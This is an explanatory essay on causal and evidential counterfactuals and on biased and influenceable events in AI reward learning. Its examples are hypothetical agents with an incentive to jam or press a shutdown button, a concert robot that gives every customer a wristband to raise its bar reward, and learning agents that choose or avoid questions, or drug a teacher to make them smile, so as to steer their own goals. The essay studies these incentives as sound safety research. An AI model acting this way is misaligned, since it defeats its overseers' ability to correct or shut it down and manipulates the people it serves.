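# Causal and evidential counterfactuals: when an agent can bias or influence an event

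## Two ways of supposing that an event had been different

A counterfactual is a supposition about what would have happened if some event had been different. Statisticians use counterfactuals to describe the effect of a treatment, philosophers use them to analyse causation and rational choice, and researchers who design artificial agents have more recently used them to specify goals. For example, a designer may want an agent to pursue one goal if a human presses a button and another if the human doesn't. Such an agent may have a motive to interfere with the button, and whether interfering helps it depends on which of two standard readings of "if the human presses it" the designer meant. A causal counterfactual supposes that an outside intervention sets the event, so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. An evidential counterfactual supposes that we learn the event happened, and leaves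 its links to causes and effects in place. The choice of reading determines whether the agent can bias the event (change its probability) and whether it can influence the event (change what determines it).

### Reading the needle and pushing it

The usual illustration, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is a barometer. Low atmospheric pressure makes the needle drop and also brings storms. The needle itself has no effect on the weather. Suppose that 1,000 days of records at some harbour look like this:

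| | Days | Needle low | Storm | Needle low and storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 200 | 180 | 100 | 90 |
| Normal pressure | 800 | 20 | 40 | 1 |
| All days | 1,000 | 200 | 140 | 91 |

The probability of a storm on a day picked at random is 140/1,000, or 0.14. A visitor who sees a low needle on the barometer should raise that probability to 0.455, because 91 of the 200 days with a low needle had a storm. This step is called conditioning, and it consists of discarding the days on which the needle was not low and taking proportions among the rest. The result is written P(storm | needle low) = 0.455, where in general P(X|Y) is the probability of X and Y together divided by the probability of Y.

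Now suppose that the visitor opens the case every morning and pushes the needle down. The harbour still gets 140 storms in 1,000 days. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this kind of supposition with a "do", so P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.14, the same as the probability of a storm on a day we know nothing about. The count still includes all 1,000 days, with the same pressure and weather as before, and only the needle's position changes.

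Pearl defines this step exactly. A causal model is a list of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and an error term for whatever the model leaves out. An intervention on the needle replaces the needle's equation with "needle = low" and leaves every other equation alone. If the model is drawn with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, the intervention erases the arrows that point into the needle.

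Intervening on the needle leaves the arrows that point out of it in place. Suppose a fisherman keeps his boat in harbour whenever he sees a low reading. The graph then has three arrows, from pressure to needle, from pressure to storm, and from needle to fisherman. Conditioning on a low needle keeps all three, so the low needle is evidence about the pressure that caused it, the storm that the same pressure causes, and the boat. Intervening to set the needle low removes only the arrow from pressure to needle. The needle is then no longer evidence about the pressure or the storm, but the fisherman still stays ashore because he acts on the reading, whatever moved the needle.

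Deliberately setting the needle counts as an intervention in this sense only if whatever sets it has no connection with the pressure, for instance because the experimenter follows the output of a randomising device. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an experimenter could instead look up the pressure and freely choose to set the needle to match, and the needle would then predict storms as well as before.

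This also suggests that the two operations differ less than their notation makes it seem. Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that one can regard the probabilities after an intervention as conditional probabilities of a certain kind. The barometer makes this plausible. Suppose that, on rare occasions, a random number generator triggers a small motor that drives the needle down. The probability of a storm given "the motor drove the needle down" is 0.14, while the probability given "the needle is low" is still close to 0.455. Both are ordinary conditional probabilities, but they condition on different events.

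### Two formulas for expected utility

Decision theorists met the same fork when they asked how an agent should suppose its own acts. An agent weighing an act A has to consider the possible states of the world S, attach a value V to doing A in each, and average. In the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage the weights in that average are the plain probabilities of the states. The theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, as Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, explains, improves on Savage's by covering cases in which the probability of a state varies with the act. Jeffrey's weights are conditional probabilities:

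EEU(A) = Σ P(S | A) · V(A and S)

where the sum runs over the states. This is the evidential expected utility of A, and evidential decision theory is the rule of choosing the act for which it is highest. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace the method to a chapter of Jeffrey's and describe it as among the first ways of formalising what "would happen" if an agent acted differently.

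The causal rival has its classic statement in a paper that Gibbard and Harper (1976), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, first circulated as a discussion paper. For Gibbard and Harper a person facing a major decision ought to ask where each available act would lead. The answers are counterfactual conditionals (if I did this, that would follow), and the weights in the average should be the probabilities of those conditionals. In the notation that Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, uses for the whole family of causal theories, the formula is

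CEU(A) = Σ P_A(S) · V(A and S)

where P_A(S) is the probability of S on the supposition that the agent brings A about. If the agent is certain that A has no causal effect on S, then P_A(S) is simply P(S), just as the chance of a storm stayed at 0.14 under the visitor's finger.

Authors who use the notation P_A disagree somewhat about what the supposition involves. Gibbard and Harper's version requires a fact about which outcome each act would have. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow illustrates the problem with this requirement using a terrible bet, in which you pay $100 for a ticket worth $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is indeterminate how the coin would have landed, then neither "you would lose $99" nor "you would lose $100" is true. Both get probability zero, so the bet has an expected utility of zero, no worse than declining. David Lewis avoided this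 by requiring only that the chances of the outcomes be determinate, and averaging over hypotheses about how those chances depend on the act. Later authors assumed even less. According to Gallow, the versions all agree when there is a fact about what each act would lead to. Fusco counts Pearl's do among the ways of defining P_A.

She explains that the evidential agent evaluates an act as if it were to learn that it had performed the act, while the causal agent evaluates it as if it were to bring the act about. For example, learning that one owns a Rolex is good evidence that one is rich, but buying one makes one poorer. An agent that bought the watch to get this evidence would be following what Lewis called "an irrational policy of managing the news", and Soares and Fallenstein report that this tendency has led to widespread dissatisfaction with the evidential theory. The causal theory also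 has problems, most famously in Newcomb's problem, where somebody has already acted on a prediction of the agent's choice.

English conditionals mark the same difference. Fusco's *Decision and Tenable Conditionals* describes two coins from a factory whose coins all have the same bias. Either every coin lands heads nine times in ten or every coin lands heads one time in ten, and the two are equally likely. If coin A landed heads, the coins are probably biased toward heads, and the probability that coin B lands heads is (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01) / 0.5 = 0.82. This is also the probability of "if A landed heads, B will too". But coin A has no effect on coin B, so the probability of "if A were to land heads, B would" stays at 0.5.

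In decision theory, the supposed event is always the agent's own act, but in the goals that concern designers of agents it is something else, such as whether a human presses a button. The choice between causal and evidential supposition is separate for acts and for goals, so an agent can select its acts by the causal formula and still have a goal defined using an ordinary conditional probability.

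### A juror who must forget the brawl

In an example by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, the causal reading seems less clearly the more sensible of the two, because the person doing the supposing already has evidence that the event took place.

Suppose a juror in Verona is hearing the case against RM, who is accused of killing a Capulet. A journalist on the witness stand blurts out that RM took part in a brawl with the Capulet gang, and the judge immediately tells the jury to disregard it. The juror's beliefs form a small causal graph. If RM was in the brawl, he is almost certainly of bad character (99.9 per cent). If he is of bad character, then given the rest of the evidence he is almost certainly guilty. The journalist and the judge would almost certainly have said what they did if the brawl had happened, and almost certainly would not have if it hadn't. The judge wants the jury to reason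 as though RM had not been in the brawl. How should a conscientious juror do that?

On the causal reading, the juror sets the brawl to "false" and cuts the arrows leading into it. The arrow from the brawl to the testimony leads out of it, so it remains, and the juror still remembers the testimony. The juror now needs another explanation for why a journalist would mention, and a judge would suppress, a brawl in which RM had no part. One candidate is a conspiracy that has put pressure on them both. The juror would ordinarily dismiss this, but the supposition has ruled out the ordinary explanation. Suppose that, without a brawl, the chance of hearing that testimony was 1 in 1,000, and that conspiracies account for half of that chance. Then a conspiracy that seemed to have a 1 in 2,000 chance becomes 50% likely. This also affects the verdict, because conspirators would have no need to frame RM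 if he were guilty. By obeying the judge, the juror becomes inclined to acquit RM, which is surely not what the judge intended.

Now suppose that the jury has also seen a tattoo marking RM as a member of the Montague gang, and knows that everyone in that gang joined the brawl. Gang membership is here a cause of being in the brawl. The causal reading cuts the arrow from membership to the brawl, so the juror believes that RM is a Montague, that all the Montagues were in the brawl, and that RM was not. These beliefs fit together awkwardly, but they lead to no further strange conclusions. The evidential reading keeps the arrow, so if RM was not in the brawl, he is not a Montague, and the juror must explain the tattoo some other way. Perhaps someone goes round Verona at night tattooing people in their sleep. The evidential juror then has to accept this tattooist as well as the conspiracy that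 both readings involve, and in a city where such things happen, it is harder to be confident that RM killed anybody.

That advantage depends on the arrow running from membership to the brawl. If the brawl was instead the gang's initiation ceremony, and taking part made someone a Montague, the arrow runs from the brawl to membership. The causal reading keeps that arrow, so the causal juror needs the mad tattooist too. The evidential answer stays the same because conditioning does not depend on the arrow's direction.

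Armstrong concludes that causal counterfactuals depend on details of the graph that can be filled in in several equivalent ways. This is true if "equivalent" means that the graphs fit the same observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two systems of equations that imply the same correlations among three measured variables but different results if someone intervened on one of them. But the two stories about Verona are different, and a juror who asked around could presumably find out whether the Montagues recruit before their brawls or through them. The causal reading therefore requires information that the correlations alone do not supply, which is more a limit on when it can be applied than a flaw in it.

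Both readings go wrong because the juror denies the brawl but keeps everything the brawl produced. The juror could instead drop those observations too, and imagine a nearby world in which nobody mentioned a brawl and RM has no tattoo. That world is not the actual one, but nothing in it is strange, and the juror can reason about RM there without invoking conspiracies or tattooists. However, this approach requires someone to specify which worlds count as near.

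### The button

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes the standard test case for agents. It involves two utility functions, Ua and Ub, and a button that a human can press only at time t. The agent should pursue Ua if the human doesn't press the button and Ub if the human does. For example, Ua might reward making paperclips and Ub might reward shutting down. The agent should also have no reason to press the button itself or to stop the human from pressing it.

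Writing the first requirement directly into the agent's goal defeats the second. Suppose the agent can expect 10 units of utility if it ends up pursuing Ua and 2 if it ends up pursuing Ub, and that the human is as likely to press the button as not. The agent's expected utility is then 6 if it leaves the human alone and 10 if it jams the button. If the figures were reversed, the agent would do best to press the button itself. A designer could try to rescale Ub to make the two expected utilities equal, but would have to know in advance how well the agent can do under each goal in every situation it might meet.

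In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use the term "indifference methods" for techniques that aim to make an agent's reward depend on certain events without giving the agent a motive to manipulate their probability. Their running example shows how easily such a motive can arise. A robot at the door of a concert gives wristbands to customers who are old enough to drink. The same robot later works at the bar, where it gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each drink it serves to someone without one. At the door, it loses a point if it asks for identification and another if a human spot check finds that it misjudged a customer. The spot checks catch one wrong decision in a hundred. Customers are as old as they look two times in three.

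Each half of this reward works well alone, but together they lead the robot to give everyone a wristband. If the robot refuses a wristband to a customer who looks too young, it can expect a reward of about 0 from that customer over the evening. If it hands one over, the expected penalty is less than a hundredth of a point, and the customer will almost certainly come to the bar still wearing it, so the robot can expect about 0.99. This happens because the reward for serving drinks depends on the wristband, as the designer intended, but the robot also decides who gets one.

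The two readings of "if" suggest two repairs for the button. Both fix a weight q between 0 and 1 in advance, so that the agent cannot shift weight towards the goal under which it does better. The causal version, which *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* gives up to a constant factor, is

q · E[Ua | do(no press)] + (1 − q) · E[Ub | do(press)]

where E stands for the expected value. Conditioning in place of intervening gives the evidential version:

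q · E[Ua | no press] + (1 − q) · E[Ub | press]

Under the first supposition, the position of the button is not evidence of what the human wanted, just as a barometer needle held in place by someone's finger is not evidence of the weather. Under the second, it is evidence of what the human wanted and of anything else that led to the press.

The second formula refers directly to a human pressing a button, which is an event in the agent's world. "Do(press)" is not yet such an event. To build it into a real agent, a designer needs a mechanism that could move the button whatever the human does, much like the random motor in the barometer, and the goal then refers to that mechanism.

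Before saying what an agent can do to the event in its goal, we have to say whether the goal depends on the human's button press or on the chance event that can take its place. It is easy to lose track of this. *The best value indifference method so far* compares the two kinds of counterfactual for an agent with a button and a quantum device that can override it. In a discussion attached to the post, the author at first maintained that the agent could affect the relevant event only by biasing it. A reader asked which event that was. It could not be the quantum event, which the agent could not affect, or the button press, which the agent could also affect in other ways. The author conceded the point and corrected the post.

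## Bias: changing how probable an event is

An agent biases an event when its choice of policy changes how probable the event is. A policy is a rule for what the agent does after every possible history, and a history is the list of its actions and observations so far. Defining bias exactly requires a way to write an event as a number and a way to compare what the agent would expect under different policies.

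### The same expectation under every policy

Suppose that the agent interacts with the world for a fixed number of steps. The indicator of an event X is a function that assigns each complete history H a value X(H), which is 1 if X happened in H and 0 if it did not. If H does not determine whether X happened, X(H) is the probability that X happened given H. For example, if X is "the coin landed heads" and nobody ever looks at the coin, X(H) is 1/2 for every H.

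For an agent that has reached history h and will follow policy π from there, the expected value of the indicator is

E[X | h, π] = Σ P(H | h, π) · X(H)

where the sum runs over the complete histories that begin with h. The event is unbiased if, after any history h, this number is the same for every policy. Otherwise it is biased. For histories that can actually come about, the words "after any history" add nothing to checking the condition at the start. If two policies gave different expectations from some h onwards, the agent could plan at the outset to reach h and then follow one or the other, and the expectations would already differ.

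Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, state the condition for an agent that is learning which of several reward functions to pursue. A reward function scores complete histories, and the agent's complete history determines each reward function's weight. The condition is that the expected weighted average of the reward functions is the same under every policy. With only two reward functions, this amounts to requiring that the event "the first is the right one" is unbiased.

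Armstrong and O'Rourke call this "unriggable". Earlier posts used "unbiased", but a note at the head of *Rigged reward learning* says the term was changed because "bias" is "very overloaded". The post itself still uses the old term. This section uses "biased", which means the same as "riggable" and does not refer to prejudice or skewed samples. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is unbiased in this sense if nothing the agent does can change that probability.

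### Averaging one step at a time

There is an equivalent condition that looks only one step ahead. If X is unbiased, each history h has a single probability X(h), whatever the agent does next. The condition is that, for every action a,

X(h) = Σ P(o | h, a) · X(hao)

where the sum runs over the observations o that might follow, and hao is the history extended by a and o. In words, the probability now equals the average of the probabilities the agent may hold after acting.

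If an event is unbiased, every policy has the expectation X(h), whatever action it begins with. The expectation of a policy that begins with a is the average on the right, so the condition holds. The proof of the converse works backwards from the complete histories. At the last step, every action leads to the same average, so the choice of action makes no difference. The same then holds at each earlier step, back to the start.

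A sequence of this kind is a martingale, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. The gambler can choose the bets and stakes, and may end up rich or ruined, but no betting strategy changes the average fortune. *The best value indifference method so far* applies the condition to single actions. An action is unbiased if the two sides are equal, and the difference between them measures how much the action biases the event.

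An event is unbiased only if one set of probabilities both averages correctly and is the same for all policies. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. *Reward function learning* describes a robot that can push a lever to make cooking, rather than washing, its task. Suppose we assign cooking a probability of 1/2 until the lever moves. That probability doesn't depend on the robot's policy, but it jumps to 1 when the robot pushes the lever, and the robot could have predicted the jump. If we instead assign cooking a probability of 1 from the start whenever the robot's policy is to push the lever, the probability doesn't jump, but it depends on the policy. No set of probabilities meets both requirements in this example.

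### Looking at a coin and turning it over

The averaging condition separates learning about an event from biasing it. In an example from *Learning and manipulating learning*, a coin has been tossed but the agent has not seen it. If the agent doesn't look, its probability for heads stays at 1/2. If it looks, the probability becomes 1 or 0 with equal chances, so the average is still 1/2. Looking makes the agent certain without changing the average. If the agent instead sets the coin to heads, the probability always becomes 1, so the average rises to 1.

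You cannot always tell the two apart by how the agent updates. The same post imagines a coin lying on a rock, which you can visit in an hour. You assign a probability of 1/2 to its showing heads in two hours, and you plan to revise this after your visit. The rule "believe what you last saw" works equally well whether you only look at the coin or pick it up and put it back whichever way you like. Your plan can therefore look like ordinary updating on evidence even though you are free to choose which side faces up.

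Whether an event is biased also depends on what the agent believes about the world. Armstrong and colleagues describe a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the answer of whichever parent the child asks. If the child knows that the parents agree, but not on what, the child learns the career by asking either one, and the probability of "banker" goes from 1/2 to 0 or 1, with equal chances. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. The child follows the same rule for using the answer in both cases.

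A procedure can look careful and still be biased. *Learning and manipulating learning* borrows the riddle of two guards, one of whom always lies, and has an AI try to find out from them whether humans prefer cake or death. Working out which guard is honest and then asking him is biased, because if the AI suspects he will say "cake", and "death" would be easier to bring about, it can stop short of becoming certain or first force him to change his answer. Asking a guard at random, at once, and taking his answer as the truth is unbiased, but the answer may well be false, so an unbiased procedure doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the right thing.

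The motives for learning and for pushing are different too. Suppose a household robot has time either to tidy, worth 6 if tidying is what its owner wants, or to cook, worth 10 if cooking is. The wrong task is worth nothing, and the owner is equally likely to want either. If the robot has to guess, it cooks and expects 5. If it can ask first, it expects (6 + 10) / 2 = 8. If it can set the owner's switch to "cook", it gets 10. The robot gains 3 by asking because it is uncertain, and a further 2 by setting the switch because one task pays better than the other. If both tasks paid 8, setting the switch would gain it nothing over asking. (A robot that couldn't ask might still toss a coin to set the switch, which *Uninfluenceable learning agents* classes as influence without bias.)

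A human's answer is a harder case than a coin. In the discussion under *Reward function learning*, the author says that when an AI asks people about their preferences, the AI learns something, the people learn something about themselves, and they also form new preferences. He thinks these effects cannot be cleanly separated. People's preferences are so contradictory and incomplete that they need to form new ones, but an AI could also manipulate people through this process. A reader replied that the part of the system that estimates preferences could use only data that people supply, and never predict how its questions would change their answers. The reader also suggested that it should obey "conservation of expected evidence", the principle that you cannot expect evidence to shift your beliefs in a particular direction. The author answered that this was exactly his definition of "unriggable",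 but he doubted that the proposed separation would achieve it, since a rule for updating beliefs about preferences is itself a learning process and could be biased like any other.

The definition does not determine which influences are undesirable. If an agent can choose whether to give a person an honest explanation that would make them more likely to press a button, the press is biased, just as it would be if the agent could offer a bribe. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be biased.

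### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert robot biases an event in this sense when it gives everyone a wristband so that it can earn more at the bar. To calculate how much it gains, we also need to know that half the customers are old enough to drink and that a human who catches a mistake at the door also corrects the wristband. The robot never asks for identification because it would lose a point by asking, which is more than it could save.

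At the bar, the robot's best policy is to serve every customer who has a wristband and no one else, so each wristband is worth one point. Its expected reward per customer is the probability that the customer reaches the bar with a wristband, minus the probability of a penalty at the door.

Suppose first that the robot is honest and gives wristbands only to customers who look old enough. It is wrong about one customer in three, and the human catches one mistake in a hundred, so the probability of a penalty is 1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300. Half the customers look old enough. The checks remove as many wristbands as they add, so half the customers have one at the bar. The expected reward is

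1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300, or about 0.497.

Now suppose that the robot gives everyone a wristband. It is wrong about the half who are too young, so the probability of a penalty is 1/2 × 1/100 = 1/200. Only the customers involved in those penalties lose their wristbands, which leaves 199/200 who reach the bar with one. The expected reward is

199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100.

The same sum for a robot that refuses everyone completes the comparison:

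| Policy at the door | Penalty | Wristband at the bar | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the customer's looks | 1/300 | 1/2 | 149/300 |
| Give everyone a wristband | 1/200 | 199/200 | 99/100 |
| Give no one a wristband | 1/200 | 1/200 | 0 |

The third column shows the bias. Before a customer arrives, the probability that they will wear a wristband at the bar can be anything from 1/200 to 199/200, depending on the robot's policy.

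The customer's age, by contrast, is an unbiased event. The robot can learn about it but cannot change it. The probability that the customer is old enough starts at 1/2 and moves to 2/3 or 1/3, with equal chances, when the robot sees the customer. Asking for identification would move it to 1 or 0. If the customer looks old enough, gets a wristband, and no penalty follows, the probability ends at 200/299, slightly above 2/3, because a check might have exposed a customer who was too young and none did.

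The designer presumably wanted the wristband to stand in for age. When the robot is honest, 67 per cent of the customers wearing one at the bar are old enough to drink. When it gives everyone a wristband, the proportion falls to 100/199, barely above the 50 per cent among all customers, so the bar also loses most of the information about age that the wristband was meant to provide. Armstrong and O'Rourke's causal repair and their default-policy repair both make the bar's reward depend on events that the robot cannot bias.

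### Doing worse by every goal

A biased event can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse whichever goal turns out to be the right one. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives a small example with two actions and two reward functions:

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function R0 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward function R1 | 0 | 1 |

The second action scores higher under both reward functions. But suppose the first action makes R0 the right one, and the second makes it R1. The agent then gets 2 from the first action and 1 from the second, so it chooses the first.

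This cannot happen if the event that selects the goal is unbiased. The two goals then have the same expected weights under both actions, so an action that is certain to do better by each goal also does better on the weighted average. A higher expected score by each goal is not enough. Suppose that the agent can find out which of two equally likely goals is right and pursue it, scoring 1 by that goal and −2 by the other. Its expected score by each goal is then −1/2, so doing nothing, which scores 0, has a higher expected score by both. But finding out is still sensible, because the agent scores −2 only by the wrong goal.

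A reader of *Why we want unbiased learning processes* found it odd that the agent knows how it will update after each action but doesn't update beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues saw the same behavior when they trained agents on a small grid version of the child's problem. Money is one step away and is worth 10 to a banker, while a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. Every move reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent gives each career a weight of 1/2 until it asks a parent. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent learned to walk to the mother and back before taking the money, for a reward of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 by the banker's goal, but that goal would have had a weight of only 1/2 without the mother's answer.

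When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned to avoid asking them, because asking would have lowered the weight on "banker" from 1/2 to 0. If it took the money without asking, it could expect a score of 4.9 by its own estimate. But this scores −0.1 under the "doctor" goal, which both parents would have told it to pursue.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if a learning process is biased, the reward functions it chooses between can be replaced, with the process otherwise unchanged, so that the agent's best policy is certain to do worse than some other policy by every one of the new reward functions. If the process is unbiased, no replacement has this effect. The way a biased process selects a goal therefore does nothing to prevent such a choice of policy, though not every biased goal leads to one.

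Removing the bias can still leave an agent with a reason to manipulate people. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an agent whose reward function is always the amount that its human teacher smiles. No policy can change which reward function the agent has, so there is no bias, but it still has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling.

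## Influence: changing what decides an event

An agent can interfere with an event without making it more or less likely. Suppose the household robot tosses a coin to set the switch instead of letting its owner set it. The switch still ends up at "cook" half the time, so the robot has not biased the switch's position.

If the robot's goal depends on the switch, the robot expects to score 8 by tossing the coin, the same as by asking. The owner does much worse, because the robot now does the right task only half the time. Judged by what the owner wants, the coin toss scores 1/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 6 = 4, less than the 5 from cooking without asking.

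The robot has influenced the switch, because the coin now decides what the owner's wishes would have decided. In the discussion under *The best value indifference method so far*, the author describes unbiased influence as replacing one chance event with another that has the same mean. A reader gives the example of an agent that builds a second robot to flip a coin and use the result to decide whether to press the button. Influence is broader than bias. It covers any effect the agent can have on an event, so an agent that biases an event also influences it.

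### Events that the initial state settles

To define influence exactly, it is easiest to begin with the events that an agent cannot influence. Let s be the initial state of the world, meaning everything that is true before the agent first acts. An event X is uninfluenceable if we can give each initial state a probability f(s) such that, for every complete history H,

X(H) = Σ P(s | H) · f(s)

where the sum runs over the initial states. The agent's actions may bring it evidence about the initial state, and this evidence may raise or lower the probability of X, but the actions have no other effect on that probability. If no such f exists, the event is influenceable.

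"The owner wants cooking" is uninfluenceable because it depends only on the initial state. We set f(s) to 1 for the initial states in which the owner wants cooking and to 0 for the others. A robot can find out which kind of state it started in by asking the owner, but if it tosses a coin instead, its probability that the owner wants cooking stays at 1/2. "The switch ends up at 'cook'" is influenceable because the robot chooses whether the owner or the coin decides it. A designer who ties the robot's goal to the owner's wish instead of the switch therefore removes the robot's reason to toss the coin.

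Armstrong and colleagues state the condition for an agent that is learning its reward function, using environments in place of the initial states in the definition above. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after every history and action. The agent does not know which environment it is in, and starts with a prior probability for each one. The learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone fixes the probability of each reward function, so that the agent's history matters only as evidence about the environment. The causal graph of such a process has no path of arrows from the agent's policy to its reward function, whereas an ordinary learning process has one because the policy affects the history, which determines the reward function.

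An uninfluenceable event must be unbiased, provided that the initial state does not depend on the agent's policy. The proof takes one line:

E[X | h, π] = Σ P(H | h, π) Σ P(s | H) · f(s) = Σ P(s | h) · f(s)

The policy π does not appear on the right-hand side, so the expectation is the same for every policy. The first equality substitutes the definition of X(H) into the formula for the expected value. The second holds because an agent's present belief about the initial state equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. Knowing the agent's policy does not change this belief because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke explain, h already lists the actions the agent has taken, and its later actions cannot alter how the world began. The argument fails if somebody predicted the agent's policy and chose the initial state based on that prediction.

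That rules out one of the four combinations of the two properties:

| | Uninfluenceable | Influenceable |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Whether the owner wants cooking | The position of a switch that the robot can set only by tossing a fair coin |
| Biased | Impossible | The position of a switch that the robot can set as it likes |

An agent that cannot affect what decides an event cannot change the event's probability, so an uninfluenceable event is also unbiased. If the agent can affect what decides the event, it can usually change the probability too, so an influenceable event is usually biased. In its corrected form, *The best value indifference method so far* describes the causal counterfactual as unbiased and uninfluenceable, and the evidential one as biased and influenceable. More surprisingly, an event can be unbiased but influenceable. This requires that the agent can choose between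 different ways of deciding the event, and that they all happen to give it the same probability.

### One question to one parent

The child who takes up whichever career a parent names can be in any of the three possible cases, depending on what the child believes about the parents. Armstrong and colleagues let the child ask one parent, once, and treat the answer as final. There are four possible worlds. Call them BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the answer that the mother would give (banker or doctor) and the second is the answer that the father would give. The child's prior assigns a probability to each world:

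| Prior | BB | BD | DB | DD | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents always agree | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The parents answer independently | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A child who asks the mother becomes a banker in the worlds BB and BD, and a child who asks the father becomes a banker in BB and DB. The career is therefore unbiased exactly when BD and DB are equally likely. This holds if the parents always agree or answer independently, but not if the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor".

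If the parents always agree, the career is also uninfluenceable, because either parent's answer shows which world the child is in. We set f(BB) = 1 and f(DD) = 0, where f is the probability that banking is the right career.

If the parents answer independently, the career is influenceable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose that some f did give the right probabilities. A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" must be in BB or BD, which are equally likely, and is certain to become a banker. So

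1/2 · f(BB) + 1/2 · f(BD) = 1

Neither probability can exceed 1, so both must equal 1, and in particular f(BD) = 1. Now consider a child who asks the father and hears "doctor". This child must be in BD or DD, which are again equally likely, and is certain not to become a banker. So

1/2 · f(BD) + 1/2 · f(DD) = 0

Neither probability can be negative, so f(BD) = 0. But f(BD) cannot be both 1 and 0, so no such f exists. In the world BD, the facts about the parents do not determine a career until the child decides whom to ask.

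This argument works whenever BD has nonzero probability, not only when that probability is a quarter, and a matching argument works for DB. The career is therefore uninfluenceable only if the parents are certain to agree. Suppose they disagree in 1 per cent of families, with the two kinds of disagreement equally likely. The career is then still unbiased and, by the definition, still influenceable, although the choice of parent makes a difference only in those families. The definition doesn't distinguish this slight influence from the much larger influence a child has when the parents answer independently.

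Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that when a designer wants an agent to be indifferent to an event, it matters more that the agent believes the event is unbiased than that the event really is, because the agent chooses its actions by its own estimates of their value.

### What the other parent would have said

A child who can ask only one question cannot tell whether the parents always agree or answer independently. In both cases, each parent says "banker" half the time. Records from a thousand other families would not help if each child had asked only one parent. The two cases differ in what the other parent would have said. If the mother says "banker", the father would certainly have said it too if the parents always agree, but would have said it with probability 1/2 if they answer independently.

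*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) defines this difference precisely. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that acts in a world whose state it cannot see directly. Two environments are equivalent if no single agent could tell from its actions and observations which one it was in. They are counterfactually equivalent if several agents sharing one environment could not tell either, even by comparing their actions and observations. Agents share an environment if the same thing happens to any two of them that take the same action in the same state on the same turn.

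Suppose we could send two copies of the child into the same family, one to the mother and the other to the father. If the parents answer independently, there is a 1/4 probability that the mother says "banker" to one copy and the father says "doctor" to the other. If the parents always agree, this cannot happen. The two families are therefore equivalent but not counterfactually equivalent. Armstrong's own example has the same structure, with two actions in place of the parents and two equally likely results for each action.

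The stricter kind of equivalence is needed to handle chance events that happen after the agent starts to act. Suppose an official will toss a coin tomorrow, and nothing the agent does can affect the toss. If the initial state contains only today's facts and the toss is truly random, f(s) is 1/2 for every initial state. But once the agent has seen the coin, X(H) is 1 or 0, so the toss wrongly counts as influenceable under the definition. We can fix this by describing the world as though the official had already tossed the coin and sealed the result in an envelope. The result is then part of the initial state, and the agent only learns it later.

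Armstrong proves that every environment can be redescribed in this way for any fixed number of turns. The new initial state lists how every chance event would turn out, for every state, action and turn, and everything after that is deterministic. His example with two actions has five states, and the general construction turns it into an environment with 488,281,250, although a simpler version with eight would do. He also proves that all deterministic versions that are counterfactually equivalent to the original agree on which probabilities an agent can get purely by learning about the initial state, so it makes no difference which version we use.

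If we required only ordinary equivalence, the redescription could change whether an event counts as influenceable. For example, we could replace the family in which the parents answer independently with one in which they always agree, and then declare the child's career uninfluenceable. Armstrong and O'Rourke use ordinary equivalence in one of their constructions, so they claim only that the resulting event is unbiased. They mention that a stricter version makes it uninfluenceable as well.

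An agent can still influence some events even if the initial state includes every chance event. Suppose the initial state includes a complete list of the parents' answers: the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". The child's career still depends on which parent the child asks. Similarly, a person's brain today contains at most a list of responses, one for each book they might read and each conversation they might have. An agent who can choose the conversations can therefore influence the person's eventual views about, say, the distant future, even though the list is fixed. This is an objection to the argument that those views are already implicit in how the person's brain works and so belong to the initial state.

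### The ghost and the diary

Another setup is equivalent to independent parents and easier to remember. Suppose a ghost has an opinion about the child's career, and is as likely to favour banking as medicine. The ghost waits until the child has chosen a parent, then possesses that parent and gives its own answer. Whichever parent the child asks, the answer is "banker" half the time, as when the parents answer independently. But here the career is uninfluenceable, because the ghost has made up its mind before the child asks anyone.

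The difference starts to matter when the child can learn something before asking. Suppose the child reads the mother's diary and then believes with probability 0.9 that she will say "banker". If the parents answer independently, the child learns nothing about the father, who will still say "banker" with probability 0.5. The child can now choose between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, so the career has become biased. If the child instead reads the ghost's diary, and it is equally strong evidence for banking, the probability rises to 0.9 for both parents, so it still makes no difference whom the child asks.

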